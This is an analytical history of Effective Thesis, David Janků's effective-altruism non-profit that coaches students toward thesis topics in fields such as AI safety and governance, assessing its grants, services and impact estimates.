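# Effective Thesis and David Janků: helping students choose thesis topics in AI safety and other fields

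## Origins: a list of thesis topics, 2017–2018

Effective Thesis is a small non-profit that helps university students choose thesis topics and research careers focused on problems it considers important. David Janků founded it in the Czech Republic in June 2017. He has a bachelor's degree in psychology from Masaryk University and a master's in organisational psychology from the University of Leeds, according to his November 2018 guest post for *The Thesis Whisperer*, a blog for research students.

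The project belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited time and money. Its members compare problems by their scale, how few people already work on them, and how much progress extra work would make. This is why the website covers subjects as different as farm animals, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Two of the fields concern AI. AI safety is research on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including the technical work called alignment. AI governance is research on the laws, institutions and policies that shape how AI is built and used.

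Effective Thesis began at the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, which members of the Czech branch of LessWrong, an online community devoted to better reasoning, had founded with a few others in the second half of 2016. Much of the movement at the time encouraged people to earn well and donate. According to the association's history of its first years, this advice suited Prague poorly, since a philosophy professor there might earn as little as $18,000 a year, but cheap skilled labour and free public universities seemed to be an advantage for research. The group planned an AI safety workshop for the summer of 2017, but had trouble finding an academic partner with time and ran workshops on rationality instead. Effective Thesis was its other attempt to influence the direction of research.

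The sources broadly agree that the project began in 2017. In *Effective Thesis project review*, published on 31 May 2018, Janků and Kulveit (2018) wrote that they had been running it for almost a year, and the Czech Association for Effective Altruism listed it among the projects of 2017 in its strategy for 2018. Individual coaching replaced the original design in 2018.

The sources differ on who had the idea. In the guest post, Janků wrote that he "came up with the idea" of the website. The review credits Jan Kulveit, a fellow member of the association, with the initial idea of steering research through thesis topics and with the later change to coaching, and says that Janků managed the project and did most of the work. Both accounts can be true if the general idea was Kulveit's and the website was Janků's, but the review is the joint account and probably the safer one. Daniel Hnyk programmed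 the site and David Horák wrote its copy, with help from other volunteers. According to Effective Thesis' *About Us* page, Hnyk had also founded the Czech branch of LessWrong.

### The founding argument

Janků's own account starts with his bachelor's thesis. He was ready to spend hundreds of hours on it but didn't know what question to study. Most of his classmates took whatever easy topic was available. He heard that a teacher in the area he liked was offering ready-made topics, so he made an appointment and accepted the one the teacher proposed. He knew nothing about it and was mainly relieved that the search was over. Afterwards, it bothered him that nobody had given the choice much thought and that nobody was likely to read the thesis.

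From this sort of experience, Janků and Kulveit argued that matching students who struggle to find topics with research organisations that lack the staff to answer their own questions would produce some useful research at very little cost to the movement's donors. They reasoned that most European universities require a thesis for every degree, so students will do the work anyway. Effective Thesis' *our mission* page now gives 300 to 600 hours for a bachelor's or master's thesis and more than 6,000 for some doctorates. The student has a supervisor, and a committee reads the finished thesis, so the university supplies quality control that a charity would otherwise have to buy.

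The case so far rests on the theses themselves and is fairly modest, since a student's first piece of research will often be of limited use to anyone else. The association also hoped that research organisations would get to know possible recruits and that supervisors would learn about unfamiliar topics from their students. The larger claim is about students' careers after graduation. Janků and Kulveit called the choice of topic "an important branching moment in a researcher's trajectory". If they are right, a small push when a student is choosing a topic can redirect a whole career, as well as the few hundred hours spent on the thesis.

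### Does the first topic fix the career?

The founders asserted this premise in 2018 without offering data. In its report on the year to June 2022, Effective Thesis said its ultimate goal was to influence whole research careers rather than single theses. It cited Jia, Wang and Szymanski's *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution* (2017) as some evidence that researchers "tend not to diverge much from their initial topic choice".

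Jia and colleagues studied papers published in the journals of the American Physical Society between 1976 and 2009, whose subject codes divide physics into 67 main topics. For each of the 14,715 scientists with at least 16 papers, they averaged the topics of the first eight papers into a list of 67 weights, and did the same for the last eight. Their measure of change, J, is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists. J is 0 if a scientist covered the same topics in the same proportions in both sets of papers, and 1 if the two sets have no topics in common. The share of scientists falls exponentially as J rises, so most changed topics only a little and a very few changed completely.

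This supports the sentence for which Effective Thesis cited the study, at least for physicists who went on publishing physics, but it doesn't show that the first topic caused the later career. Someone who likes superconductors will choose them at 23 and may still be studying them at 60. If an adviser had talked her into a different thesis, she might have drifted back within a few years. Separating taste from lock-in would require students who got their first topics for reasons unrelated to their interests, and the study has no such group. The study also doesn't examine theses, and a physicist's first eight papers can extend well past the doctorate. Anyone who left physics before their sixteenth paper is missing from the sample, which probably excludes many of the people who moved furthest.

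Jia and colleagues could reproduce the curve with a toy model in which a scientist walks along a beach, taking random steps left or right and picking up shells, which represent papers. Neighbouring stretches of beach share most of their topics. Because the steps are short, careers end near where they began, and moving the starting point would move the whole career. Effective Thesis hopes the same is true of students, but the model assumes this disputed point rather than supporting it, because its walkers start at random places and have no tastes.

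Other studies suggest that the first topic is less binding. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2018) used journals from the same society and found that physicists now switch between topics more often than earlier generations did, though they switch least early in their careers. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) followed more than 500,000 pairs of mentors and mentees in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. Mentees moved gradually from their mentors' main topics to the mentors' side interests and to topics of their own, but the new topics took more than 20 years to bring them more citations than the mentors' main ones.

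A survey of 270 life scientists by Pauline Mattsson and Sotaro Shibayama, which the Institute for Future Initiatives summarised in *A research paper from Prof. Sotaro Shibayama's group*, found that a scientist's first topic affected how novel their work was for over ten years, even after they had changed topic. This doesn't show whether a first topic keeps scientists stuck in a field.

The most useful figures for students are probably in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026), which analysed all 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one large public research university between 2013 and 2023. Of these, 38.5% were for a programme outside the subject of the applicant's last degree. The average move of this kind was associated with a 0.80 percentage point lower chance of admission, against a baseline of 15.0%. Those who enrolled after such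 a move also graduated at a rate 10.7% lower, but published about as much as everyone else. Changing discipline before the PhD is therefore common and carries a fairly small penalty, and changing topic within a discipline presumably carries a smaller one. The penalty seems to be larger for established researchers. Times Higher Education's *Scientists face 'pivot penalty' for changing research focus* (2025) reported on an analysis of more than 25 million papers in which the impact of new work dropped steeply the further its author had moved from earlier work.

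Effective Thesis came to hold a view similar to this. On its older website, it tells bachelor's and master's students that they can probably shift focus later if they stay in academia. It also suggests, from its own experience, that lock-in is stronger in economics, psychology and engineering than in the life sciences or philosophy. By 2020 Janků described the PhD as the "lock-in point" in many disciplines. The founding premise is thus most plausible for doctoral students, but the project's first recruits can't have included many of them, since the founders expected each recruit to spend only 200 to 300 hours on the thesis.

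### The website and its first year

Effective Thesis began as a catalogue of thesis topics. Janků wrote to organisations working on problems that effective altruists rank highly and asked for questions they wanted answered but had no capacity to research. He also asked them to consult with any student who took one up, both to keep the work relevant and because students try harder when they have an interested reader. The team turned each question into a profile explaining why the topic mattered and what to read first. Students filtered the profiles by discipline and interest and chose their own topics.

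After nearly a year, the team had put in about 1,500 hours and had 12 students working on its topics. Janků and Kulveit estimated that this would yield 2,400 to 3,600 hours of extra research. They divided the £5,400 budget by 12 to get roughly £450 for each "trajectory change".

That figure is too favourable to the project for two reasons. First, it leaves out nearly all the labour. Even if the whole budget had gone on wages, the team would have earned £3.60 an hour. At £10 an hour, their time would have added £1,250 per student, and each hour they worked led to only about two hours of thesis work. Second, the founders had counted a student writing on a listed topic as a "change". That count didn't show whether those students had changed course or would have found a similar topic without the website.

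Greg Colbourn, a private donor, funded the project at first, and the founders were looking for about $12,000 more to get through 2018. Google gave the project an advertising grant that let it spend $10,000 a month on search advertisements, and a marketing company, Brainlabs, managed the account for free. After several months, the advertisements hadn't brought in any students who wanted to work on one of the topics. The team had been bidding on general phrases such as "thesis topic" and planned to try the titles of well-known papers in each discipline instead. Word of mouth and posts in effective altruism groups on Facebook did work. These methods were cheap, but they reached people who had already heard the ideas and were more likely than strangers to have found such a topic on their own.

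By May 2018 the founders had interviewed two students who had finished their theses. Both had written on AI safety and were looking for jobs in the field. They credited the project with showing them that a thesis on AI safety was possible and with helping them find a specific problem. This help may have been very valuable, because the field was young and beginners mostly had to learn without textbooks or teachers, according to the Czech association's strategy for 2018. But both students had also taken advice from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, and had been in touch with other groups. Janků and Kulveit admitted that they could not easily tell what the thesis had added.

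### Doubts about the list

By then the founders had lost confidence in the catalogue. The best research organisations were short of time and proposed few topics, so the coverage depended on who happened to answer. Wild animal suffering took up a disproportionate share because the organisation working on it had been especially helpful. Many topics were interesting but too hard for a master's thesis and perhaps for a doctorate. For many others, students would struggle to find a suitable supervisor. Most students had never written a thesis and didn't know the field, so they were badly placed to choose from a list. Janků adds in his guest post that students could find nobody in their faculty to supervise the topic they liked, still had to narrow topics down, and had no way to judge whether a topic suited their skills and plans.

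They settled on individual coaching as the remedy, in which somebody who knew the research would suggest topics to fit the student. They also considered asking academics to offer such topics to their own students, since most students ask a teacher anyway, as Janků had done.

One commenter on the review disagreed that the list was the problem. The commenter had kept a list of topics while supervising the undergraduate dissertation modules in economics at Essex and Exeter, and reported that it "seemed to work well". The commenter had in mind applied projects tied to a specific dataset, such as a cost-effectiveness estimate or a fresh analysis of an old trial. Organisations in the movement had more data and more questions than they could handle, and they could ignore a student's analysis if it turned out badly. The commenter granted that such projects might not suit people aiming at theoretical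 academic careers, and saw them more as a stepping stone to a job in an applied research organisation.

This is one person's recollection, without figures, and it concerns a different goal from the one the founders cared about most, but it does cast doubt on some of their reasons. The complaint about intractable topics doesn't apply to narrow questions that come with data. The commenter was also running the dissertation modules, so someone in the department was presumably willing to supervise each topic on that list, while a student who chose a topic from the Effective Thesis website still had to find a supervisor.

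## Coaching and published research agendas, 2018–2020

Janků and Kulveit had launched thesis coaching by May 2018, so that students could talk to a researcher instead of searching a catalogue. A student applied through the website, and Janků looked for a volunteer who knew the broad area, usually a researcher from the effective altruism community. The two normally had a single call, and the volunteer spent about an hour on each student. Janků then asked the student what the coaching had changed, in what he called an impact interview. He planned to follow up again once the thesis was finished, six to twelve months after the coaching. A grant let him test this design from August 2018.

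The coach's help depended on what each student brought. One philosophy student arrived with three topics in global priorities research (work, mostly in philosophy and economics, on which problems deserve resources first), and the coach helped him pick the one that best suited his situation. Another had a broad topic and needed help narrowing it. The catalogue could have given them only ready-made questions, which neither needed.

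By June 2020 Janků had more than 40 researchers willing to advise, most of them doctoral students or recent PhDs. He thought that people well into a PhD could often spot good topics in their own discipline, and that relying on them saved senior researchers time and trained future mentors. Tomáš Gavenčiak, who wrote the website's guide to alignment research, was among the most active coaches. Effective Thesis' *1:1 Advising* also names Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the mathematics underlying AI. She advises students of mathematics, computer science and similar subjects. Effective Thesis lists Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT working to make AI systems more interpretable and robust, among its experts. Kosoy and Casper may have joined after 2020.

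Coaching sessions later became shorter. Effective Thesis' *Apply for coaching*, still online in January 2026, lists them as 30 minutes long. By then the organisation had stopped taking applications for this version of the service and was sending students to a newer one.

### Applicants and results

| | First five months (from August 2018) | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 111 | 173 |
| Weak applications, or students Janků could not help | about a third | 92 (53%) |
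| Stopped replying | about a third | 14 (8%) |
| Used the coaching and gave an interview | about a third | 67 (39%) |
| Doctoral students among applicants | 19% | 11% |
| Applicants from a top-100 university | 28% | 38% |

Coaching reached more people than the catalogue, which had reached 12 students, probably in part because the project was better promoted. Janků had stopped relying on search advertisements and was presenting the project at effective altruism conferences and through student groups. 80,000 Hours had also mentioned it in a post. His guest post for *The Thesis Whisperer* brought in 11 of the first applicants.

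Although the total rose, applications fell from about 22 a month (111 in five months) to about 14 a month (173 in a year). Far fewer students dropped out in 2019, but Janků turned away or couldn't help a much larger share of applicants. His figures combine poor applications with good ones he couldn't help, so they don't show whether he had become stricter or the applicants had become worse. The share of doctoral students also fell, which is a concern for the project because the case for steering a career through a thesis topic is strongest for them.

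Students in the first group rated the coaching 7.3 out of 10 for usefulness on average. They also estimated its counterfactual impact on their decisions about study, research and careers at about 50%, meaning that roughly half of the effect would not have happened without the programme.

I would trust such answers on some points more than others.

Students know whether they had heard of a research organisation before the call, or whether they used reading the coach sent them, but nobody can observe what they would have done without the call. The averages also leave out the two thirds of applicants who were never interviewed, and the interviewer had himself founded the service and arranged the help. Most importantly, the students answered before they had finished their theses or taken their next jobs, so they were reporting what they intended to do.

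Even the percentages are hard to interpret. Janků gave one law student's choice of topic a counterfactual figure of 40%, and a reader asked whether this meant a 40% chance that the student would have chosen the same topic anyway, or whether it meant something else.

The answers are a better guide to what students wanted. About a third of the first group valued general advice on a research direction, a third advice on academic careers, and a third help with a topic they already had. Janků accepted that professors or careers offices might have given some of this advice just as well, and he usually estimated a smaller impact for students who mainly mentioned careers or their own topic. The most common reason coaching didn't have a larger effect was that the coach hadn't suggested a specific enough topic. More students reported getting specific topic suggestions in 2019, but Janků still doubted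 that finding a topic was the main service they needed.

### Students interested in AI

Janků knew which problems interested 79 of the people who applied in 2019. Sixteen named technical AI safety, 15 animal welfare, 13 AI governance and 12 global priorities research. The two AI fields together made up 37% of the 79. But among the cases he considered best, global priorities research and animal welfare were the most common.

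One possible reason is that students keen on AI safety were already well connected. Janků came to think that people deeply involved in effective altruism could get similar advice from people they already knew, so coaching would help them less. He didn't offer this as an explanation for the AI figures, though, and there were so few of the best cases that the pattern may be due to chance.

A mathematics student who applied in 2018 already planned to write his master's thesis on AI alignment but couldn't find a suitable supervisor at his university. Janků put him in touch with a coach, who became his supervisor. The student co-authored a paper on alignment with the coach's guidance, and by 2020 he was applying for doctoral programmes to continue in AI safety. The lack of a supervisor had also stopped users of the old catalogue. Coaching solved that problem for this student because the coach,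 a volunteer, took on far more than an hour's work.

In the other case, a student with an honours degree in pure mathematics, excellent marks and a published paper applied in 2019 for help with her next step. She read about AI safety and global priorities research, tried some AI safety research, and spoke to people at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, including the economist Philip Trammell. She decided to move into economics to work on global priorities. She thought there was about an 80% chance that she would otherwise have stayed in pure mathematics, and said the main benefit was that the process forced her to spend time thinking about her options.

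Effective Thesis could reasonably count her as a success, since she changed discipline and could explain why. From the standpoint of AI safety, though, a talented mathematician looked at the field and went elsewhere. An adviser who covers many problems will have some cases like this. They are probably good for the student, but because of them, the number of people who arrive interested in AI is a poor guide to how many end up working on it.

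### The research agendas

Students continued to want specific topics, and the lists remained available. By May 2019 Janků was describing promising research paths for each discipline instead of promoting individual topics. He had also added an "Agendas" page, which collected the research agendas of organisations and individuals in effective altruism. A research agenda is a published list of open questions that its author thinks worth answering.

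At least one student, a philosophy undergraduate, took her thesis topic from the Global Priorities Institute's agenda after reading it on the website. Janků then introduced her to a researcher at the institute for feedback. She said that she wouldn't otherwise have read the agenda and would probably have chosen whatever topic seemed likely to get the best grade. People outside the coaching programme also used the page. *Research agendas, questions, and project lists*, a topic page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, links to it as an external resource.

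The version in Effective Thesis' *Explore research agendas related to the topics we recommend* was still online in January 2026. Its AI governance entries are:

- Allan Dafoe's agenda, written at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford
- the Center for a New American Security's agenda on AI and global security
- the Future of Life Institute's survey of questions on robust and beneficial AI
- projects and empirical investigations suggested by AI Impacts
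- Luke Muehlhauser's 2014 questions about superintelligence
- open questions from the Center on Long-Term Risk
- the AI section of the Legal Priorities Project's agenda
- a 2021 collection of ideas by Markus Anderljung and Alexis Carlier

For technical safety, the page lists two agendas from MIRI and one each from Paul Christiano, Stuart Armstrong and Vanessa Kosoy. It also lists the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda on cooperation and conflict, a reading list from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and a draft on AI from the Global Priorities Institute. That draft dates from November 2023, and every other dated AI entry is from 2021 or earlier. The page is therefore a decent record of the questions researchers were asking before many of them turned to large language models, but a poor guide for a student choosing a topic now.

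Effective Thesis had a loose rule for which research agendas it included. They came from people in or near effective altruism, and readers could suggest changes in a shared document.

### The profiles

Effective Thesis took more care over its profiles, each of which introduces one research direction and suggests questions by discipline. *How we write our profiles and advice* describes the method. The team started from the priorities of organisations that rank global problems as effective altruists do, such as 80,000 Hours and the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The site therefore had a profile on anti-ageing research but none on cancer, which many more people already study. The team then collected open questions from published agendas and asked reviewers to suggest others. A relevant expert wrote or reviewed every profile.

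The team chose reviewers for their expertise and publications, but also for signs of the same "prioritisation mindset" it had looked for in its source organisations. These reviewers can catch mistakes about the research, but they are less likely to object that the whole direction is a bad use of a student's time, because the team chose them partly for sharing its way of ranking problems.

Effective Thesis's *Governance of artificial intelligence*, last updated in November 2023, has suggestions for nine groups of disciplines. A historian could study how American nuclear strategists influenced policy in the early Cold War, as a guide to how technical experts might influence AI policy. A lawyer could ask whether European AI rules will spread to other countries, and an economist could ask which tasks firms will face the most pressure to automate. Rick Korzekwa, Jenny Xiao and Lennart Heim commented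 on an earlier version.

Effective Thesis' *Human-aligned artificial intelligence* is the technical counterpart. Gavenčiak wrote it, and several alignment researchers, including Neel Nanda, Rohin Shah and Dan Hendrycks, reviewed parts of it. Its suggestions include mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what a neural network has learned by examining its internal parts, and debate, a proposed method for aligning AI systems. It is more up to date than the agendas page, but the team last revised it in January 2023, and its example of a current language model is ChatGPT. The organisation has since copied it to a newer website, where it still has the January 2023 date.

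Effective Thesis warns students that they will need to narrow most of the questions in its profiles before using them in a thesis. This is fair advice, but many students found narrowing a question the hardest part.

### The question databases

Effective Thesis next tried searchable databases, covering AI safety, biosecurity, global health and animal welfare. Its *AI Safety research questions database* has entries dated August 2024 and is still labelled "prototype". The first entries all concern AI governance. Lewis Hammond proposes studying who should be liable when interactions between several AI systems cause harm, and Ben Bucknall proposes work on the access that outside auditors need. These are recognisable thesis topics from named researchers, which is what the founders had wanted in 2017.

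Other entries are much too broad. One is the question of how dangerous the capabilities of advanced AI models will be and how soon they could arise. The team marked it as suitable for every level from "undergraduate or less" to PhD and gave the neighbouring entries the same levels, so students can't use the column of levels to find a manageable topic.

In *Effective Thesis' Thesis Questions*, online in November 2025, the organisation tells students that it has evaluated all the questions for their potential impact. The page has placeholders where buttons should be. One featured question, how to design AI systems that reliably follow human values as they become more capable, covers roughly the whole of alignment research.

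By April 2026 the team had combined its older databases with outside agendas and used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help synthesise the material. Effective Thesis offers the result as another prototype in its *Resource Library*, beside a generator that produces research questions in a minute or two. A generator may well solve the problem of finding a narrow enough question, since a student can keep asking for something smaller. But it doesn't supply an organisation that wants the answer or a supervisor who can judge it, and Effective Thesis recommends using the generator only as a starting point.

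### Janků's view of where the impact came from

Janků scored the first group of students on how good each change of plan was and how much of it the coaching had caused. The results looked log-normal to him, with mostly small values and a few very large ones that made up most of the total. This pattern is common when an outcome is the product of several factors. He had fewer than 40 interviews and had assigned the scores himself, so the exact shape is unknown, but it is plausible that a few students accounted for most of the total. If so, the average rating of 7.3 is a poor measure of the project's value, which would depend on a handful of people who became good researchers and had changed direction mainly because of the coaching. Janků thought it could take two or three years to learn what even these students had done.

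This view also changed what he expected from the theses. After his 2019 update, a reader asked whether anybody had used the students' research. Janků replied that most students hadn't finished, and asked what would count as use. The reader meant a citation by a researcher, policymaker, charity or other organisation, and had thought the project aimed to produce work somebody would use.

Janků conceded that he had promoted it that way early on, but he had since given direct use a lower priority because influencing a person's career or building their skills seemed much more valuable. Many organisations also seemed unready to take help from students, and a thesis usually took about seven months, sometimes as long as two years. He promised to keep tracking direct use and to change his mind if the data warranted it.

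His reasons are good, but the change made the project harder to judge. Anyone can check whether a charity has cited a thesis, but checking whether a career was redirected requires knowing what the person would otherwise have done. Effective Thesis did later claim some direct use of students' research. Its *Shape the Future Through Impactful Research* credits a student's work on governing autonomous weapons with citations in international discussions, but doesn't identify any of them.

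In June 2020, Janků compared advising students with other ways of influencing which research gets done. Funders can pay for promising work, but they need researchers who already want to do it. Institutes can put several people on a question full time, which he considered the safest way to get good research, but they are hard to scale. Workshops such as AI Safety Camp let people try research and meet mentors. He also listed prizes, such as the Forethought Foundation's for undergraduate theses, and the Future of Humanity Institute's Research Scholars Programme, which gave researchers mentoring and time to explore.

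Effective Thesis gave people information and encouragement but couldn't supervise or pay them. Janků argued that governments fund most researchers and leave them fairly free to choose their topics, so advice could redirect work that the movement's donors would not have to pay for. This is a reasonable argument for cheap advice, but in the clearest AI safety case from these years, the student needed a supervisor, and advice alone would not have helped him.

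In 2019 Janků wanted to keep promoting coaching mainly within effective altruism, because its members seemed to benefit most. A year later he favoured people at the edge of the movement or outside it, since committed members could find similar help elsewhere. He especially wanted to reach talented students in non-English-speaking countries who had not gone to the most famous British and American universities. The first group's results could fit either view. Newcomers dropped out more often, so fewer of them benefited, but those who stayed may have had more to gain.

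On 25 November 2020, Janků advertised for a project manager to take over Effective Thesis. He wrote that it was time for him to move to another role and that he would remain available as a mentor. The new manager would inherit the list of researchers who advised students, about four volunteer web developers, and three other volunteers who each worked 10 to 15 hours a week. One of the three spent most of her time coaching new students and collecting feedback. The job was half-time and paid $1,450 a month before tax. Janků had secured the salary for 11 months, after which the new manager would have to raise money for their own pay and everyone else's.

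## A paid organisation and its measured results, 2021–2023

Janků was still at Effective Thesis in May 2021, when it advertised for a project manager, as it had in November 2020. He planned to lead the project together with whoever got the job and to concentrate on strategy himself. The pay was still $1,450 a month for half-time work, but he could now promise it for only six months. A second post, for a content manager, offered $500 to $800 a month for about ten hours a week. Janků wanted somebody he trusted to look after the website's material so that he could think about it less.

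In June 2021 the project made its first three hires: a head of coaching, a content manager and a second project manager. Together they did the work of about two full-time staff. A grant in July paid for roughly three full-time posts, split among six roles. Over the following year Effective Thesis had an average of 2.65 full-time-equivalent paid staff and spent about $160,000, including $143,367 on salaries. It also set up a non-profit registered in the Czech Republic.

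Sophie Kirkham was the content manager. She and another team member, Adela Novotna, contributed heavily to the evaluation that Janků published in August 2022. By March 2023, Silvana Hultsch was managing director, responsible for the team and its internal operations, and Diwangna Kathuria was marketing and communications director. Effective Thesis then had six long-term volunteers and eight paid staff, five of them close to full-time and three working about ten hours a week. The paid staff were all self-employed contractors who had to arrange their own taxes, insurance and pensions.

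Effective Thesis seems to have had trouble keeping a head of coaching. According to the list of posts on the EA Forum's *Effective Thesis* page, it advertised the role in July 2021, a month after the first hires, and again in October 2022, when it described coaching as its most important service.

### The grants

Before 2021 the project ran on small sums. EA Grants, a programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid for the coaching trial that began in August 2018. In August 2019 the EA Meta Fund, which pooled donations for projects that support the movement, added $10,000. Its managers explained in EA Funds' *July 2019* (2019) that one to three hours of an experienced researcher's time might influence about 300 hours of a student's time. They were impressed that Janků had found 44 coaches, who could take on at least twice as many students as they were coaching. The managers expected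 what they learned from the grant to be more valuable than its direct results.

EA Funds' *EA Infrastructure Fund* (2020) records that the same fund, by then renamed the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), gave Janků another $20,000 outside its normal rounds. Later that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) listed a $15,000 grant for general support. The listed funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who used the fund's recommendation process, though people often credit the grant to the fund itself. The announcement gives no reasons for individual grants. The process favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about, so the grant doesn't imply that the advisers as a group thought highly of Effective Thesis.

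A grant from the EAIF in mid-2021 turned the project into an organisation. It provided $239,200 to cover a year's costs, including three full-time-equivalent staff (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021, *May-August 2021*). Michael Aird, the fund manager who assessed the application, considered the project's impact to date "decent but not amazing". He thought the track record was reasonable for such a small budget and the plans were "pretty good", and said that whether he recommended further funding would depend on what this grant achieved.

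Those four grants with known amounts total $284,200, about 95% of it from the EAIF under its two names. An aggregator of grant data also lists $303,000 from the EAIF in October 2022. *June 2023* (Barnes and Zhang, 2023) covers the fund's grants from that period but describes only a selection made in 2023, which doesn't include Effective Thesis. The figure is therefore unconfirmed, but it is plausible, because in August 2022 Effective Thesis estimated that continuing on its current path would cost $316,200 a year, and that October it named the EAIF as its most recent funder.

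### What the new services achieved

The staff added services to meet needs that coaching calls often couldn't. In October 2021 they opened a database of potential supervisors and started a newsletter of early-career research opportunities. They also published a list of funding sources, which had 53 entries by mid-2022, and launched an online community in March 2022. The organisation later ran an Exceptional Research Award, published a reflection on it in January 2023, and began developing workshops on research skills that students are unlikely to learn at university.

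In June and July 2022 the team evaluated coaching, the two databases, the newsletter and the community, using a survey, interviews and desk research. It sent the survey to 549 people and received 97 replies (about 18%). People whom a service had helped were probably more willing to reply, so the results are likely to overstate how much all five helped.

Even so, the supervisor database rarely helped users find a supervisor. Of the 25 respondents who had used it, one found a PhD supervisor and one found a mentor for matters unrelated to a thesis. Users still called it moderately useful, mostly for career advice and for widening their network. The team suggested that they might have meant the guidance sent out with the database, or another service. Lack of a supervisor had stopped students since the days of the catalogue, and being listed in the database didn't commit anyone to taking a student.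 The database was more useful to the organisers of research fellowships at three existential risk initiatives, in Cambridge, Switzerland and Stanford, who told the team that it had helped them find between 5% and 30% of the mentors they needed.

Eight survey respondents had applied to something on the funding list, and most thought they would have heard of it anyway. The team then asked the funders whose entries had attracted the most clicks, and found that at least seven of their applicants had learnt of them from the website. Three of the seven received money. This is better evidence than the survey because it is based on actual applications and grants, but it doesn't show that the three would have missed the opportunity without the website.

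Forty-seven of the newsletter's 293 subscribers replied, and about half of those had used something in it. Some had won places on the Stanford or Swiss fellowships, one had got a job at the Global Priorities Institute, and another had received money from Open Philanthropy for a master's degree. Respondents generally said they would not have heard of these openings elsewhere, though the team had expected them to learn of them through other newsletters. The community was less successful. The 37 members who replied found it slightly useful, and most of them had made no new connections there.

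Seventy-two students replied about coaching. They most valued introductions to people and career advice, ahead of help in choosing or refining a topic. This surprised the team, although Janků had doubted in 2019 that a topic was the main thing students needed. Contacts and advice may be just as valuable to a student, but if they are mostly what students gain, the founders' argument about the choice of topic explains less of the benefit.

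### Who applied

Between June 2021 and June 2022, 294 students applied for coaching, up from 174 the year before. New visitors to the website rose from 10,294 to 18,723. To attract more people, the team had interviewed researchers and community organisers from 26 non-English-speaking countries, compiled almost 500 contacts, and tried to reach most of them. It also promoted particular research directions and avoided the effective altruism label, partly so that weak student work wouldn't reflect badly on the movement.

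About two thirds of the applicants had already spent significant time on effective altruism's ideas or in its community, and at least half had heard of Effective Thesis through the movement's conferences, student groups, forum or careers advice. The team concluded that the organisation was so far acting as "an internal service for the EA community". This matters for its counterfactual impact, because Janků thought that committed members could often get similar advice from people they knew.

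The outreach may have changed who applied. Only 45% of applicants were from the five countries where the movement is largest, compared with 69% of the movement's members. The share studying at a top-100 university fell to 24%, from 29% a year earlier and 38% in 2019. Janků had wanted to find talented students outside the famous universities, so the fall could be a success, but it could also mean that applicants were getting weaker. Computer science students, who had made up 6% of applicants in 2020, became noticeably more common, and philosophy students became less common.

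Effective Thesis had meanwhile hired a communications director, an online marketer with several years' experience in higher education. Kathuria held that role by March 2023, and in September 2023 she published her own review on the EA Forum, *My learnings from a year of handling outreach at Effective Thesis*.

### From nine cases to 135

The team assumed that most of its impact came from a small number of students, as Janků had argued since the first coaching trial. It therefore counted the students whose research path it believed it had improved. It called them "high-impact cases" and classed them as short-term or long-term according to how lasting the change was.

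One student coached by Effective Thesis was doing a master's in mathematical logic and computer science and held a scholarship for the top 0.5% of German students. The student was already interested in AI alignment, but said that Effective Thesis had encouraged them to pursue it by showing them how supportive the field was. Their coach also suggested the PIBBSS fellowship, which brings ideas from the study of living and social systems to AI safety, and they got in. The student estimated an 80% chance that they would not have found such useful career advice elsewhere. If that is right, coaching helped a strong candidate enter AI safety sooner, or made them more likely to enter it.

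Koen Schoenmakers took the topic of his undergraduate philosophy thesis from the Global Priorities Institute's agenda, which he had found on the Effective Thesis website. He then did a master's in health and social psychology, worked on biosecurity with a Stanford lab he had also read about through Effective Thesis, and accepted a PhD place at Harvard in moral psychology. The website may well have helped him at more than one step, but his first thesis topic clearly didn't determine his career. He said the impact of the Stanford position was hard to judge because he didn't know which candidate he had beaten to it.

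The team found 15 new cases in 2022, up from 11 the year before, though it also searched somewhat harder that year. Help with a research direction or topic came up in eight of the 15 cases, internships, jobs or other openings also in eight, and funding in four.

To estimate the year's full impact, the team started from the nine short-term cases among people who had applied since June 2021. It put the response rate at 21.6%, after adjusting for more engaged people being more likely to reply, and so multiplied the nine by five. Only a third of the year's students had reached their thesis deadline, so it multiplied by three again, which gave 135. To estimate how many of these changes would last, it used the 36 short-term cases it knew of from earlier years, 19 of which (53%) had become long-term. Applying that rate to the 135 gives 71 long-term cases. The year's spending of $160,000 works out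 to about $1,200 per short-term case and $2,250 per long-term case.

Every observed case therefore stands for 15, and one doubtful judgement about a single student moves the total by the same amount.

Multiplying by five assumes that people who didn't reply had successes as often as those who did. The team conceded that 135 was "perhaps still a bit inflated" for this reason, but didn't think the problem changed the bigger picture and left the correction to the reader. If the non-respondents had no successes, the estimate falls from 135 to 27 cases (nine times three), at about $5,900 each. That assumption is deliberately harsh, but the team had also searched its networks for successful people who hadn't filled in the form, and all nine of that year's cases came from the form. If dozens more existed, this search would probably have found a few.

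Multiplying by three may count some unfinished theses twice. The team reasoned that students with later deadlines hadn't yet had a chance to report. But it had sent the survey to everyone who used a service that year, and 40 of the 72 coaching respondents had not submitted a thesis. The team could also identify a case before the thesis was finished. Jin Qian, one of its published examples, was still working on her PhD about wildlife practices in China's food systems. If the nine include students like her, some unfinished theses were already in the count before it was multiplied.

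The 135 cases would equal 46% of the 294 people who applied for coaching that year, and some applicants never receive any. A share that high is hard to reconcile with the assumption that a small number of cases produce most of the impact.

The conversion rate is less of a worry. Of the 36 earlier cases, 31 came from previous reports. The team discovered the other five only because their effects had lasted, and it could not count changes that it missed and that then faded. Of the 31 from previous reports, 15 (48%) lasted. (The published figures are off by one, since 15 and five make 20 rather than 19.) Some of the 31 were only about a year old and might still prove lasting, so 48% could be too low.

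This table uses the 48% rate throughout and changes only the two multipliers.

| Assumption | Short-term cases | Cost per short-term case | Long-term cases | Cost per long-term case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both multipliers are right | 135 | $1,200 | 65 | $2,450 |
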